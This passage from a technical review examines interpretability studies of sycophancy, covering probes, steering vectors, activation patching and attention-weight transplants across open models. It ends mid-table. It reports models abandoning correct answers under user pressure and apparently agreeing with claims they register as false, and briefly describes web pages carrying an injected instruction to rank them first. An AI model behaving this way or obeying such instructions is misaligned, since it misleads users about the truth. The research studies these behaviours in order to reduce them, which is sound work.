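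The test of sufficiency is harder to interpret. Pandey silenced every head and then restored the shared ones in order of importance. With just one of its 1,600 heads restored, Phi-4 agreed with 41% of false claims. The intact model agreed with only 1%, so the restored head did not reproduce normal behaviour. With nearly all its heads silenced, Phi-4 could hardly process the question, and its "yes" may have had little to do with the user's opinion.

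### Registering the error and agreeing anyway

Pandey compares two explanations of sycophancy. One is "blind agreement", in which the model doesn't distinguish the user's true claims from false ones. The other, which Pandey concludes is correct, is that the model detects the user's error and agrees anyway.

If so, this counts against the idea that models give in because they neglect the evidence. Such neglect would leave too little of the model's knowledge at the final token to tell a false claim from a true one. But Pandey found heads whose output at that token differs when the claim is false. The relevant knowledge has therefore already reached the point where the model produces its answer, and something else must outweigh it. Increasing attention to the evidence would then supply information the model already had.

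These heads also carry a signal that an attention map would miss. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey found that the top shared heads attended to much the same tokens whether the user was right or wrong, mainly punctuation and template words such as "Am" and "correct". The value vectors at those tokens differed. This comparison doesn't show whether pressure shifts attention, though, because the user states an opinion in both prompts.

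Training results also suggest that sycophancy can fall sharply while the signal remains. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and its sycophancy rate was 3.5% instead of 39%. The two models had similar numbers of shared heads among the top 72, at 51 and 57. Pandey also trained Mistral-7B to disagree with false claims, which cut its sycophancy from 28% to 2%. A probe trained on the user's true and false claims still worked almost equally well on plain statements.

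The head rankings average over all the false claims, including those the model rejected (72% of them for Gemma-2-2B). The average could therefore differ between true and false claims even if the signal was missing whenever the model gave in. To show that a model registers an error and still agrees, a researcher has to find the signal in the conversations where it agreed with a false claim.

In one analysis, Pandey separates prompts where the model resisted from prompts where it gave in, and converts the residual stream at each layer into logits as if that layer were the last. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked at 20.1 in layer 19, then shrank to 8.9 by the last layer. Pandey interprets the peak as the model reaching the right answer and overriding it late. But the two groups already differed strongly at layer 19. If the model had registered the error equally well in both,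 the gap should have been small in the middle layers and grown later. Llama-3.1-70B comes closer to this pattern, since its gap was largest at the last layer.

Some of Gemma-2-2B's agreement with false claims is probably due to a lack of knowledge. If it had the knowledge to answer some questions and answered the rest at random, an accuracy of 69% would mean that it had the knowledge for about 38%. But a lack of knowledge alone can't explain why it agreed with 81% of false claims after attention heads were silenced, because it would have been answering at random on only about 62%.

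Chen and colleagues, who traced the user's stated opinion through three text models, raise a different objection. They argue that because Pandey contrasts correct with incorrect opinions, the selected heads "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion". A head that passes the user's preferred answer to the final token would do so whether the user is right or wrong, so its contribution would mostly cancel when Pandey subtracts one average from the other, leaving whatever depends on the truth of the claim.

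The results in Gemma-2-2B support this objection. Silencing Pandey's heads made the model agree more, as expected if they help it resist, whereas silencing the heads that Chen and colleagues identify as carrying the opinion makes models agree less. The objection weakens Pandey's claim to have found a circuit that sycophancy shares with lying. It is less of a problem for the claim that models register errors, because that claim requires heads that respond to the truth. But it leaves open which components outweigh those heads.

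Trivia prompts also contain no evidence that a model could fail to use, so results from them don't rule out that a video model gives in because too little information from the video reaches the final token.

### What probes find and where steering works

Genadi and colleagues used probes and steering to study content-free pushback. Each of their probes estimates the probability that a reply is sycophantic from an activation $h$:

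$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$. In Gemma-3-4B, probes on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and probes on the MLPs reached 97.3% at about layer 10. The signal was strong in only a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers.

The vector $w$ points in the direction in which the probe finds activations more sycophantic. Genadi and colleagues steered by pushing activations the opposite way during the run. They compared this with random vectors and with a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly. These are the sycophancy rates on TruthfulQA:

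| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random vector in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe vector in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe vector in MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe vector in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The most accurate probes gave some of the weakest steering. In Gemma-3, steering the residual stream achieved nothing, although a probe there could identify sycophancy almost perfectly. If the probe was detecting an apology the model had already written, changing the representation of that apology would not necessarily change the model's decision to give in. Probes with an extra layer detected the signal in more of Gemma-3's heads, but steering with them worked less well than steering with linear probes.

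Steering the attention heads of Llama-3.2 clearly worked, but a random vector in the heads had about a third of the effect. The result for Gemma-3 is much less certain. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that was the test set, Gemma-3 abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

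Genadi and colleagues don't report a correction rate, but we can calculate one from their figures. In Gemma-3, accuracy before the pushback was 52.4% without steering and 54.8% with it, and accuracy afterwards was 42.6% and 53.6%. Subtracting the correct answers the model kept from its final correct answers leaves the ones it corrected. Calculated this way, steering raised the correction rate from about 24% to 39%. In Llama-3.2, the rate fell only from about 25% to 23%. The user challenges the model's answer without supplying another. Steering therefore didn't simply make the models stubborn. In Gemma-3, more of the gain in final accuracy came from correcting wrong answers than from keeping right ones.

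The same intervention helped less on other question sets. On MMLU, it lowered sycophancy from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma-3 and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama-3.2, where the system prompt lowered it slightly more, to 58.3%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the rate fell from 53.4% to 46.7% in Llama-3.2 but only from 52.4% to 51.5% in Gemma-3.

Genadi and colleagues also compared their vectors with a known "truthful" direction, which separates true from false answers. Within heads, the vectors pointed slightly away from this direction (mean cosine −0.22). Steering Gemma-3 along the truthful direction raised accuracy but left the sycophancy rate unchanged. This seems to contradict Pandey's finding that the directions for false claims by users and for false statements were aligned, with average cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 in the top heads. Pandey attributes the discrepancy to differences in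 prompt format, but the two studies also measured different things. Pandey's sycophancy direction separates wrong users from right ones, whereas Genadi and colleagues' separates replies that give in from replies that don't. A model can represent the user's error in much the same way whether or not it gives in.

### Steering acts after attention

Genadi and colleagues found that the heads whose probes worked best attend strongly to the user's doubt, and they suggest that steering works by reducing the weight on that doubt. The steering formula doesn't do this. A steered head produces

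$$o_i'=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j+\alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and is negative when the aim is to reduce sycophancy, and $\sigma$ is a scale factor. By the time the researcher adds the last term, the head has already computed its weights $a_{ij}$ and copied information in proportion to them. The added vector is the same whether the head gave the user's doubt 90% of its attention or none.

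The vector could cancel something that the head copied from the doubt, or it could push later layers towards the original answer through a route unrelated to the doubt. Either would lower the sycophancy rate, so a lower rate doesn't show that attention to the doubt caused the reversals.

Steering may change attention in later layers, because heads there compute their queries and keys from the altered residual stream. It may also change the text the model writes, which later tokens attend to. Researchers could test the first possibility by steering the model while holding attention weights in the later layers at their unsteered values. If the benefit disappeared, it would have depended on a change in attention, though not in the steered heads. Testing whether the steered heads cause reversals by attending to the doubt would require blocking that attention in those heads.

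### Steering one kind of agreement without another

A steering vector that reduces agreement with false claims may reduce agreement with true ones too. Buchan (2026) tested for this in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* by having the user take both sides of each topic. The vector was the average activation before Llama-3-8B disagreed minus the average before it agreed, and Buchan added it at layer 8 of 32.

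Steering reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, mostly matters of taste such as cats versus dogs. It also reduced agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Agreement started above 90% in both groups, so this 75-point difference doesn't come from one group having more room to fall. A random vector produced a difference of only 7 points. But the loss on facts depended on the prompt. Without the user's request to answer as a friend would, a vector half as strong cut agreement with facts from 100% to 70%.

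In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated behaviours more cleanly. They computed separate vectors for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims and praise of the user, using questions the models could answer correctly without pressure. In Qwen3-30B, adding the vector for false claims changed agreement with such claims by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers. The largest change in either of the other behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Smaller Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern, though steering praise in Llama-3.1-8B had side effects of 7.9 points.

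The two results are compatible. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in Qwen3-30B's early layers (cosine 0.99) and nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.07). Buchan steered at an early layer with a vector that combined both kinds of agreement, so a change in only one would be surprising. But steering later may not be a simple fix, since Buchan's vector had almost no effect at layer 24.

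In their main experiments, Vennemeyer and colleagues took models that almost never agreed with false claims and used a steering vector to make them agree more often. This shows that the vector can produce sycophancy, but not that ordinary sycophancy arises in the same way. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies five modes of sycophancy by having models play five characters in the same situation, so the recorded activations may partly reflect the acting rather than ordinary sycophancy.

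## Activation patching and causal mediation

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one that the same model produced on a different prompt, rather than adding a vector the researcher chose, as steering does. Researchers can use it to measure how much of the user's influence passes through a chosen place in the network.

### How a patch works

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure. Applied to the atmosphere question, it has five steps:

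1. Write two prompts that differ only in the thing under study. The plain prompt asks the question. The pressured prompt also says "I believe it is oxygen."
2. Run the model on the plain prompt and save its activations. This is the source run.
3. Run the model on the pressured prompt and record its answer. This is the receiving run.
4. Repeat the receiving run, but overwrite the activation at one site with the saved one. The site can be the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of an MLP or the output of a single head. Later layers then compute from the new value.
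5. Measure how far the answer has moved back towards the plain run's.

The usual outcome measure is a logit gap, here the logit of "nitrogen" minus the logit of "oxygen", written $L$. Suppose $L$ is +4 in the plain run, −2 in the pressured run and +1 in the patched run. The *normalised logit difference* is the share of the change that the patch undoes:

$$R=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{pressured}}}{L_{\text{plain}}-L_{\text{pressured}}}=\frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)}=\frac{3}{6}=0.5.$$

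A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's gap. This patch also restores the answer, because $L$ is positive again. A patch with $R=0.3$ would raise $L$ only to −0.2, and the model would still output oxygen.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied to language models by treating heads and neurons as mediators. Let $L(u,m)$ be the logit gap when the prompt is $u$ and the chosen site has the activation it would have under prompt $m$. Then

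$$\begin{aligned}\text{total effect}&=L(\text{pressured},\text{pressured})-L(\text{plain},\text{plain}),\\ \text{direct effect}&=L(\text{pressured},\text{plain})-L(\text{plain},\text{plain}),\\ \text{indirect effect}&=L(\text{plain},\text{pressured})-L(\text{plain},\text{plain}).\end{aligned}$$

(Vig and colleagues divide each effect by the plain run's value. Plain differences are easier to follow.)

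In the example, the total effect is −6. The patched run gives $L(\text{pressured},\text{plain})=1$, so the direct effect of the pressure is −3. "Direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through this site. It may still pass through dozens of other components, and choosing another site would divide the total differently.

Measuring the indirect effect takes one more run, which uses the plain prompt but patches in the site's activation from the pressured run. If that run gives +3, the indirect effect is −1. The direct and indirect effects then add up to −4, while the total effect is −6. The remaining −2 occurs only when the pressure acts through the site and around it at the same time.

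### Why the effects of several sites need not add up

Suppose the user's opinion passes through the final token's residual stream at layer 13 and is still there at layer 14. Patching either layer might restore 0.8 of the difference. The two effects would then sum to 1.6 because they count the same information twice. The sum is too low when two heads both deliver the opinion and either is enough. Patching one head restores nothing because the other still delivers the opinion, so the effects sum to zero even though patching both heads restores the full difference.

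Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man" in prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured the change in the ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she". In GPT-2 small, the effects of single neurons summed to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Part of this gap arises because effects that add in logits multiply in a ratio. Many small effects that sum to 4.0 would have a joint effect of about $e^4-1$, or 54, even if the neurons did not interact. For attention heads, the sum was within about 11% of the joint effect in every version of GPT-2.

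Patching neighbouring layers together can also exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched windows of three, five and ten MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, and the peaks were 1.4 to 1.75 times the summed effects of the single layers.

An ordinary patch changes the input of every later component, while *path patching* lets the copied activation reach only one of them. Suppose patching an early head restores "nitrogen". The early head might have changed what a later head retrieves, or it might have raised the logit of "oxygen" directly. If the patch works equally well when only the later head receives it, the early head affects the answer through the later one.

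### Separating the opinion from the answer

Chen and colleagues used patching to find where a stated opinion enters the computation. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on four-option MMLU questions, mostly in science and medicine. Each prompt ended with the opening of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token was the model's answer. Each question had three versions, as in this example where helium is correct:

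| Prompt | User's opinion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | D, helium |
| Opinion | "I believe the answer is (B)" | B, hydrogen |
| Label-swapped | None | B, which is now the label for helium |

With only the first two prompts, a researcher couldn't tell heads that carry the user's opinion from heads that retrieve whatever answer the model is about to give, because copying the activations of either kind from the plain run could restore "D". In the label-swapped run, the answer also changes from D to B, but without a user opinion. A site that matters in both comparisons is therefore part of ordinary answer retrieval, while a site that matters only after an opinion is related to the opinion.

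They first used the *logit lens*, the layer-by-layer conversion into logits that Pandey also used. In Llama, the four answer letters stayed near 25% each through layer 16, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. After that, the correct letter rose in the plain run, while the user's letter rose in the opinion run. But the logit lens can detect information only once the model has put it in the form of an answer.

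The researchers patched the final token's residual stream one layer at a time. Copying from the plain run into the label-swapped run had almost no effect until layer 17, where the effect jumped. Copying from the plain run into the opinion run began to work around layer 12. Something that would later produce the wrong answer had therefore reached the final token about five layers before the model retrieved any answer. Retrieval began at layer 18 in Mistral and layer 28 in Gemma.

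### The heads that carry a stated opinion

Patching each head's output at the final position revealed two groups of heads in Llama. From layer 17 on, a head's effect in the label-swapped run closely matched its effect in the opinion run (correlation 0.85). Before layer 17, the match was weak (0.26), and a few heads had large effects only after an opinion. Chen and colleagues call the ten strongest of these *opinion heads*. Linear probes could read the user's answer from their outputs but largely could not read the correct answer. In the later retrieval heads, probes could read the answer the model went on to give.

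The test included only questions on which Llama gave in, so the share of sycophantic answers started at 100%. Patching the four strongest opinion heads lowered it to 13.5%. Zeroing a single opinion head raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 percentage points and lowered plain accuracy by at most 6 points. Zeroing a small set of these heads removed most of the sycophancy, though in Mistral and Gemma the opinion was spread over more heads.

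The ablation result probably overstates the effect somewhat, because the heads were removed in an order based on the same two accuracies that the test reports. More importantly, the user was always wrong, so the test can't show whether silencing these heads reduces the model's acceptance of valid corrections just as much.

Chen and colleagues also examined what these heads pass on by copying a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one with a different wrong opinion. Copying a retrieval head's output substantially raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer, while copying an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect. They conclude that an opinion head carries something like a pointer to "the option the user named", which later heads resolve using the rest of the prompt. The role of the later heads is an inference from the order of the layers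 and from the probes. Path patching from the opinion heads to the retrieval heads would test it.

The opinion heads were largely the same when the form of the opinion changed, but not when the user stopped naming an answer:

| Form of pressure | Correlation of head effects | Shared among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a trivia question with no options | 0.85 | 8 |
| Opinion in a second turn, after the model has answered | 0.73 | 8 |
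| Opinion that describes an option without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

The figures are for heads before layer 17 in Llama. The first three rows each compare a format with the original, and the last row compares content-free pushback with an objection that also names an answer.

Some heads that reduced giving in when the user named an answer increased it under content-free pushback. After the pushback, probes could read the model's original, correct answer from several of these heads, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress it. That fits the patching result, but the probes don't show whether a head raises or lowers that answer's logit. The source run was also the first turn of the conversation, before the model had answered, so the patch removed more than the user's doubt. Using a second turn with a neutral request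 as the source would better isolate the effect of that doubt. The finding also rests on few models, since Gemma gave in to content-free pushback on 0.8% of the questions it knew, leaving only 12 examples.

### Why one attention map cannot stand for all sycophancy

If these results hold, the same model can abandon its answer through two different mechanisms. Early heads bring the user's answer to the final token when the user names one, but a largely different set of heads appears to suppress the original answer when the user only expresses doubt. An attention map of the first set would reveal little about the second kind of reversal.

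The two cases may even look opposite on an attention map. A head that suppresses a particular answer must first get information about that answer, perhaps by attending to the model's earlier reply. The head could therefore attend strongly to the correct answer just before the model abandons it.

What an attention map can show also depends on the layer. If a user's opinion is encoded in the final token at layers 12 to 16 and changes what the model retrieves from layer 17 onward, a map of the later layers shows an effect of that encoding. The drop in attention to the video in REVEAL's later layers could be such an effect, though its models and task were different.

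### Late layers and authority

Wang and colleagues had earlier located the change in Llama-3.1-8B at similar layers. They gave each option a score by rescaling the four answer logits at every layer:

$$DS(x)=\frac{l_x-l_{\min}}{l_{\max}-l_{\min}}.$$

The scores were similar in the first ten layers whether or not the user gave a false opinion. They diverged around layers 16 to 19, where the user's answer became the highest-scoring option. When an opinion was present, the model never strongly preferred the correct answer. The measure always gives the highest option 1 and the lowest 0, so it can make a trivial difference look decisive, but the timing agrees with Chen and colleagues' retrieval stage.

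The patching experiment by Wang and colleagues is less informative. They chose the layer where the output distributions of the two runs differed most, which was layer 32 in Llama. Copying that layer's activation from the plain run into the other run cut sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the opposite direction raised it to 47% in plain runs. But layer 32 is the model's last layer, so its activation nearly determines the answer. Copying it is close to copying the answer, so the experiment can't show where the user's influence entered.

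Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attached a wrong hint to medical exam questions and varied who gave it. When the source was a board-certified physician, Llama-3.1-8B kept 15% of its correct answers, Qwen3-8B kept 29% and Gemma-2-9B kept 34%. The same hint from a first-year medical student had far less effect. Under the physician's hint, the wrong answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma, the same layers where Chen and colleagues place the start of retrieval.

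Joswin and colleagues argue that the hint erases the model's knowledge. They trained probes on runs without a hint to read the correct letter from the final token. On questions where Gemma gave in, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28, well below the 25% expected from guessing. But in the runs used to train the probes, the model usually went on to give the correct letter, so the probes may have learned to read the model's coming answer instead. Such probes would fail in the same way whenever the model gave in. One of the paper's own examples is also evidence against erasure. Asked to reason step by step about a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, Gemma worked out the right laboratory values, as it had without the hint, and then picked the physician's option, which contradicted them.

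Joswin and colleagues also subtracted the activations without the physician's hint from those with it, and added the difference to the run without the hint. This flipped 63% to 82% of the answers. The addition exactly reproduces the activation from the hinted run, so the experiment is an activation patch of the whole residual stream at the final token. Adding the average difference over all questions flipped no more than 7%, and they conclude that the signal is specific to each question. However, averaging over hints for A, B, C and D would cancel the part that encodes the hinted letter, so separate averages for each letter would be a fairer test.

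The two studies disagree about authority. Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise changed the sycophancy rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any of seven models. Their users described themselves and gave their opinion before the question, while the medical hints came from a third person and followed the options. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's claim from the start of the prompt to the end raised sycophancy in all five models, by up to 9.9 points. But position can't fully explain the disagreement, because the next study put its claims before the question and still found that models ranked the sources of those claims.

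### Where the behaviours come from in training

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families, from base models through each available stage of post-training. They separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far a suggestion moved it. If $\hat a$ is the model's own answer and $x$ the suggested one, then

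$$\text{gap}=\log p(\hat a)-\log p(x),\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_{\text{without suggestion}}-\text{gap}_{\text{with suggestion}}.$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Every base model already gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. In ten comparisons between types of claim across the families and datasets, base models and the released models trained from them ranked the types in the same order in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training mainly increased the model's lead over its second choice, by a factor of two to twenty.

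When a user pushed back in a second turn without giving a reason, the base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version abandoned more answers than its base model did, regardless of its initial certainty. In the Tülu-3 family, this increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example replies, and later preference training reduced it. But Genadi and colleagues found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up about half their answers when challenged without a reason, so the pattern may not hold for every family.

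This partly agrees with the work on heads. Chen and colleagues found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama shared seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten retrieval heads. The average effect of the early heads more than doubled after post-training, from 0.051 to 0.116. They describe this as amplification, but they measured the effect as a share of each model's own change in logits. A larger share need not mean a larger absolute effect, and Yao and colleagues found that post-training left the influence of a professor's or user's claim roughly unchanged in Llama-3.1.

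However, the studies divide sycophancy differently. Models process an opinion stated in a second turn with mostly the same heads as one stated in the prompt, but in the training study its effect was more like that of pushback. "I think the answer is X" flipped between 12% and 52% of post-trained models' correct answers in a single turn, but between 61% and 100% in a second turn, often regardless of certainty. Perhaps a second-turn opinion brings in the user's answer through the opinion heads and also triggers a learned tendency to back down. Patching both sets of heads in the same conversations could test this.

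The four studies also reach very different levels of detail:

| Study | Smallest part of the model changed | Result for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One whole layer, the last | Preferences separate at layers 16 to 19 |
| Joswin and colleagues | The final token's residual stream at one layer | The hinted answer takes over at layer 17 |
| Chen and colleagues | The output of one head at the final token | The opinion arrives from about layer 12, and retrieval starts at layer 17 |
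| Yao and colleagues | None, only prompts and training stages | Deference to a claim precedes post-training, and giving in to bare pushback follows it |

The agreement on layer 17 is solid, but it concerns when an answer becomes readable. Only the head-level patches provide evidence about how the opinion got there.

### Dependence on the prompts and the metric

A patch can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda found that two ways of corrupting the same sentence, adding noise to a name or replacing it with another name, identified different heads as important. Chen and colleagues' plain prompt lacks the whole opinion sentence, so their "opinion heads" might respond to any mention of an option, whether or not the user endorses it. This is plausible because Yao and colleagues found that the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the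 effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. Using such a sentence in the source run would isolate the endorsement. The label-swapped prompt can't do this because it also lacks the extra mention.

The metric can also mislead. In the earlier example, a patch that merely damaged the model might leave both answers equally likely, which would raise $L$ from −2 to 0 and count as restoring a third of the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately for this reason, though they still prefer the logit difference to other metrics. Measuring probabilities instead can hide a head that strongly suppresses the correct answer. If that answer has a probability of 3% before the patch, no head can lower it by more than 3 points. Chen and colleagues' ablations help to rule out general damage, because accuracy under pressure rose while plain accuracy hardly fell.

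### Restoring and corrupting

Copying plain activations into a pressured run asks what can restore the correct answer. Copying pressured activations into a plain run asks what can break it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests aren't mirror images. With two heads, A and B, patching only A gives these results:

| How the model works | Plain activation of A copied into the pressured run | Pressured activation of A copied into the plain run |
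|---|---|---|
| It gives in if either head carries the opinion | Still gives in | Gives in |
| It gives in only if both heads carry the opinion | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer |

In the first row, only corrupting reveals that A matters, and in the second, only restoring does. Chen and colleagues report the restoring direction, so their search for single heads could miss some that back each other up. Patching heads cumulatively partly makes up for this, but only among heads that had already been selected. Running the head patches in both directions would be better.

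### Patching part of an activation

Some researchers patch a single direction within an activation, hoping to isolate one piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can produce an effect through a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between runs, +1 in the plain run and −1 in the pressured run, but no later component reads it. Later components do read the second, but it is 0 in both runs. Now patch the pressured run along the diagonal direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

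$$(-1,0)+\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}-\left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\right)v=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the answer may change, even though neither coordinate had carried the user's influence to the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the test for it would also flag a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, since that direction keeps only 20% of its effect in the test. They add that the suspicious patches in GPT-2's MLP layers changed the answer as intended at most 4.2% of the time, which is weak evidence of any structure. Their criticism of the test is convincing, but the arithmetic above is still correct, so a successful patch along one direction needs further support, such as evidence that earlier components write to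 that direction and later ones read from it.

Chen and colleagues copied each head's entire output, so the objection doesn't apply to their main results. It would apply to a search that chose a single "sycophancy direction" by how well patching it changed the answer.

### Several circuits for the same results

More than one account of how a model works can fit the same patching results. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that computes $x-x+x$. Its output is $x$, but either positive term could count as the one that copies the input, while the other two terms cancel out. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise warn that a set of components sufficient for a behaviour may not be the smallest such set.

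Tests on new cases can narrow the possible explanations. If opinion heads copied the letter "B", different heads should matter for trivia questions without letters, but they didn't. If the heads carried the wrong answer itself, their outputs should also work in unrelated questions, but mostly they didn't. Many combinations of heads still remain possible, particularly in Mistral and Gemma.

### Questions chosen because the model gave in

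Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly, including after every swap of labels and contents, but got wrong under pressure. If several wrong options worked, they used the one that moved the model most. Even so, Llama gave in on just 32.8% of the questions that passed the earlier screens. This selection makes sense because a patch can't restore an answer that pressure didn't change. But it doesn't explain why the same opinion fails to sway the model on the other two thirds.

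The opinion heads may do the same thing whether the model reverses its answer or keeps it. Yao and colleagues found that within one checkpoint the push of "I think the answer is X" varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the gap it had to overcome grew several-fold. So in a single turn, whether the model reverses an answer may depend mostly on how firmly it held that answer. Patching the opinion heads on questions where the model resisted would show whether their push is as strong there. The effect can be measured with the logit gap, which can change even when the answer doesn't.

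### Small models and short answers

The patching studies all used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and read the answer from a single token. Yao and colleagues repeated their single-turn measurements on models of up to 72 billion parameters and found a similar push. This is some evidence that the behaviour carries over to larger models, but not that the findings about heads do. In the trivia test, Chen and colleagues let the model answer in its own words, but they still measured the effect of patching only on the first token.

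This limitation is serious for longer replies. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B changed its answer only when it could write a full reply, so there would have been nothing to restore by patching the token after the user's challenge. A researcher would have to patch at several points in the reply, including before and after any apology, while keeping the earlier text fixed. Otherwise the patched model might write different text, which could itself restore the answer.

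None of these four studies gave the model an image or document it could ignore. In a video model, a false claim might act through similar opinion heads, reduce what the model copies from the video, or both. Distinguishing these routes would require patching both the heads that read the video and those that read the claim.

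## Transplanting attention patterns between runs

When Chen and colleagues copied a head's output from one run to another, they transferred the combined effect of its attention weights and the value vectors those weights were applied to. Testing the attention explanation requires separating the two, most directly by copying only the head's attention weights from the run without pressure and leaving the pressured run's value vectors in place. If this restores the right answer, the pressure must have worked at least partly by changing that head's attention weights.

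### Weights without values

For one head at the final token, the two kinds of patch produce different sums:

$$\text{whole output: }\sum_j a_j^{\text{plain}}\,v_j^{\text{plain}}\qquad\qquad\text{weights only: }\sum_j a_j^{\text{plain}}\,v_j^{\text{pressured}}.$$

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had already split heads this way in GPT-2 small, sending copied activations separately into the queries, keys or values of chosen heads. A prompt containing pressure has extra words for which the plain run has no attention weights, so a researcher can copy weights only over text that both prompts share.

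Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, transplanted attention patterns between runs on 489 four-option factual questions. The user first asks the question and says that the choices will follow. In the plain prompt, the next message begins "I don't have a preferred answer here." In the pressured prompt, it begins with an appeal for one wrong option, based on logic, credibility or emotion. The same options then follow in both prompts. A system message tells the model to put accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user.

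The experiments used Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B. When a model had answered the plain prompt correctly, the appeal made it choose the promoted option in 30% (Gemma) to 55% (OLMo) of cases. The patching experiments included only successful appeals on questions that all four models could answer, and excluded cases where the top two options were nearly tied. This left 277 prompt pairs for Llama, from 64 questions.

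In a second task, the model chooses the best of four web pages for a search query. In the pressured version, one page has an added instruction to rank that page first. This task has no right answer, so Sun and colleagues use the model's choice without the instruction as the reference.

### Heads that copy an option

Sun and colleagues first copied each head's whole output at the final token, one head at a time. In Llama, head 24 of layer 17 raised the probability of the correct option by 47.28 percentage points, while the next best of the model's 1,024 heads raised it by 12.00. Each of the other models also had one or two heads that stood out. They call these *decision heads*.

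The evidence suggests that Llama's decision head passes on an answer that other parts of the model have already marked, rather than working out the answer itself. The head's outputs fall into four clusters, one per option, and three dimensions capture 84.54% of their variation. When an appeal succeeds, the output jumps from the cluster for the correct option to the cluster for the promoted one. Copying only those three dimensions from the plain run raised the correct option's probability by 50.41 points, while copying everything else changed it by −0.36 points.

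The same four clusters are already present in the option tokens before the head reads them. Applying the head's value and output matrices to the average vector for option C's tokens gives a vector that points in almost the same direction as the head's output when it selects C (cosine above 0.99 in Llama). So the head copies the identity of whichever option it attends to. It reads that identity mainly from the line break at the end of each option rather than the letter at the start, and this would be easy to miss on an attention map.

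### What the weights alone restore

Sun and colleagues then copied only the decision heads' attention weights over the list of options. These are the gains in the correct option's probability, in percentage points:

| Decision head | Whole output | Weights only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, layer 17, head 24 | 47.28 | 42.10 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-3 12B, layer 29, head 11 | 65.72 | 56.87 | 0.87 |
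| OLMo-2 7B, layer 18, head 19 | 36.42 | 27.05 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 24, head 29 | 28.36 | 19.93 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 24, head 31 | 36.10 | 28.16 | 0.78 |

In every case, transplanting the attention weights alone recovered most of what transplanting the heads' whole output did. This is strong evidence that much of the appeal's effect passes through these heads' attention. It also shows that the correct option's value vector was still mostly usable in the pressured run, even though the appeal comes before the options and could have altered their vectors so much that attending to the correct option no longer helped.

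The effect doesn't divide neatly between attention and values, so Llama's ratio of 0.89 doesn't mean "89% attention and 11% values". Suppose a head splits its attention between two options, and its output is its push towards the correct one. In the plain run, the correct option has a weight of 0.8 and a value of +4, and the wrong one has a weight of 0.2 and a value of −4. Under pressure, the weights become 0.3 and 0.7, and the values shrink to +3 and −3.

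| Weights from | Values from | Push towards the correct option |
|---|---|---|
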